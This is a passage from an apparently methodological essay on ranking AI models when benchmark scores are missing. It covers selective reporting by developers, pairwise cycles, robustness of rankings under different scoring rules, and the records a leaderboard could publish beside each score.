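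Comparing systems only on tests they share discards data. Most pairs of models in the repository Every Eval Ever have no test in common, and requiring tests that all models share is even stricter. Huang calls a comparison "unsupported" if it needs results that one of the systems doesn't have. AgentRewardBench, a collection of four agents' attempts at web tasks, has no runs by Llama 3.3 on its visual tasks, so a comparison of all four agents has to drop those tasks.

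Leaving out the visual tasks also affected the agents with complete results. GPT-4o had the highest success rate on those tasks, and its gap behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet grew from 1.1 to 2.4 points when Huang dropped them and weighted the remaining three groups equally. Some of the change comes from the new weights, but Llama's missing results should not affect whether Claude beats GPT-4o, so it is better to choose the shared tests separately for each pair.

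#### Developers choose the shared set

Using only shared tests doesn't undo selective reporting, because the shared tests are those on which both developers chose to report results. Either developer can remove a test from the comparison by withholding its result, as B's developer did. A developer that knows its rival's scores before publishing its own can leave out exactly the tests on which it loses.

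#### Cycles

Pairwise comparisons may also fail to add up to a ranking. Take three new models, each with one score missing:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | – | 70 |
| Model B | 70 | 80 | – |
| Model C | – | 70 | 80 |

A and B share only the first test, where A wins by 10 points. B and C share only the second, where B wins by 10. C and A share only the third, where C wins by 10. These pairwise results form a cycle, so they can't put the three systems in order.

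With complete results, comparing averages can't produce a cycle, because each model has a single average and the three averages can be ranked. This cycle exists only because each pair was compared on a different test. Depending on the missing scores, any of the three models could come first. For example, if A scored 90 on the second test, C scored 60 on the first and B scored 65 on the third, the averages would be 80 for A, 71.7 for B and 70 for C.

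A cycle is still a useful warning. If one ability number per model explained the scores, A's lead over B, B's lead over C and C's lead over A would add up to zero. Here they add up to 30 points, so either the scores are very noisy or the models have different strengths. A linked scale would hide this by rating the three as equal. The organiser should look for such cycles and run one of the missing tests.

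### Rescoring under rival rules

The last check is to recalculate the ranking under several defensible rules and report the best and worst rank each model gets. Six of the seven rules tried earlier on the three-model table rank all three models. Under those six, A comes first or second, B anywhere from first to third, and C second or third.

Several papers test whether a ranking survives a different choice of weights or averages. Two of them are *FinTrace* (2026), which scores models on financial tasks, and *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which measures how much models change the way they answer when the prompt changes. A third, *Position* (2026), reranked two HELM leaderboards by each model's weakest score instead of its mean.

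| Ranking | Agreement between rules | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| *FinTrace*, 13 models | Kendall's tau of at least 0.974 | Same top three |
| *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* | Kendall's tau of at least 0.79 | Same top four and same bottom two |
| HELM Capabilities, 22 models | Rank correlation 0.87 | Models moved up to 8 places |
| HELM Lite, 54 models | Rank correlation 0.89 | Models moved up to 21 places; no overlap between the top fives |

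The *FinTrace* order hardly depends on the rule. Its thirteen models form 78 pairs, so a tau of 0.974 means that a single pair swapped places. HELM Lite is a better warning against relying on a high correlation, because none of its top five models by mean score is in the top five by weakest score, despite a rank correlation of 0.89. Reporting each model's range of ranks would show this.

Ravikumar points out that moving the confidence threshold from 0 towards 100% covers all possible rewards for right, wrong and declined answers, so an organiser can use it to test a ranking under every rule for declined answers. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) rescored four sets of published results this way and found eight pairs of models that swapped places at penalties for wrong answers below 2.3. In one pair, a model with 16% accuracy overtook one with 39% at a penalty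 of 0.834, which is below the penalty of 1 that AA-Omniscience uses.

Those examples vary the scoring but not the treatment of whole missing benchmarks. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre varied both when it tested a ranking of countries, WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025). It simulated many versions of the index with different estimates of the missing data, different weights and two kinds of average. WIPO (2025) reports that all the published ranks fell inside the resulting 90% intervals. This is only modest reassurance unless readers also know the width of each country's interval, because a very wide interval would contain almost any rank.

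A rank range can be too wide if the organiser includes an absurd rule, so the organiser should fix the list of rules in advance. It can also be too narrow if the rules share a mistake. For example, reweighting, blending and prediction all wrongly put B first for the same reason.

Sampling noise adds to the uncertainty from the choice of rule. Huang reranked the coding leaderboard SWE-bench Verified, giving equal weight to each of the 12 software projects that its 500 problems come from. Of the 45 pairs of systems in the top ten, five had a clear winner, one depended on the weighting and 39 were too close to call. After correcting for making 45 comparisons at once, no pair had a clear winner.

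### Disagreements about what the ranking is for

These checks can determine whether a gap affects the ranking. If two people disagree about whether B's missing score would put it first or last, the break-even values show what each must believe about that score, and running the missing test resolves the disagreement.

More evidence won't settle a disagreement about what a ranking is for. Fable 5.1's scores on SRE Bench with and without fallback answers are both correct, but they apply to different customers. A user who needs a model with no serious weakness has reason to rank models by their weakest score, while a user who can send each task to a different model doesn't.

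Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, argue more generally that leaderboards and their users value different things. Cost is one example. Huang compared four systems on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the best choice for buyers who would give up less than about 5 percentage points of success to save a dollar per attempt. For buyers who would give up more, o4-mini is better. An evaluator can calculate this threshold, but only the buyer knows how much success they would trade for a dollar.

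Disputes over how to fill gaps can be about a leaderboard's purpose as well as statistics. *Ranking with Confidence* rejects filling gaps with the lowest value, which is a poor estimate of a missing score. An organiser may still use the lowest value to encourage developers to publish everything. Publishing both the estimated and the penalised score lets readers see how much of a model's low rank is due to the penalty for unpublished results.

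### What to publish beside each score

Readers can run most of these checks themselves if the leaderboard publishes the right records. For the invented model B, they might look like this:

| Record | Entry for model B | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | Answered 94% of items, declined 4%, blocked 2% | Apply their own penalty |
| Coverage | 3 of 4 tests | Calculate worst-case bounds |
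| Reason for each gap | Test 4: developer published no result and won't say whether it ran the test | Choose a shift |
| Who ran each test | Developer: tests 1 and 2; leaderboard: test 3 | Judge how freely the developer could select |
| Rule for gaps | Prediction from other scores (62.5) | Replace the fill value |
| Break-even values | 62 against A, 35 against C | Judge how firm B's place is |
| Date of the rule | 2 March 2026, before any results | Rule out a choice made to suit the winner |

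If a model has more than one score on a test, the leaderboard should keep them all. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept one score per cell and gave the developer's release post priority over independent leaderboards. This rule is simple and consistent, but it keeps only the developer's figure when the two disagree. Their table also stores each score's source and settings, such as the reasoning effort, prompt style and testing software, which would be a good model for a leaderboard's records.

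The scoring software needs a version number too. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* describes how Hugging Face rescored 3,751 models in February 2025 after finding that its software had rejected correct maths answers in unexpected formats. The average score on the maths test rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking although the models had not changed.

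An organiser who has to change a rule after results are in should date the change and publish the ranking under both the old and new rules. Without the old ranking, readers can't tell whether a model rose because it improved or because the organiser treated its empty cells differently.
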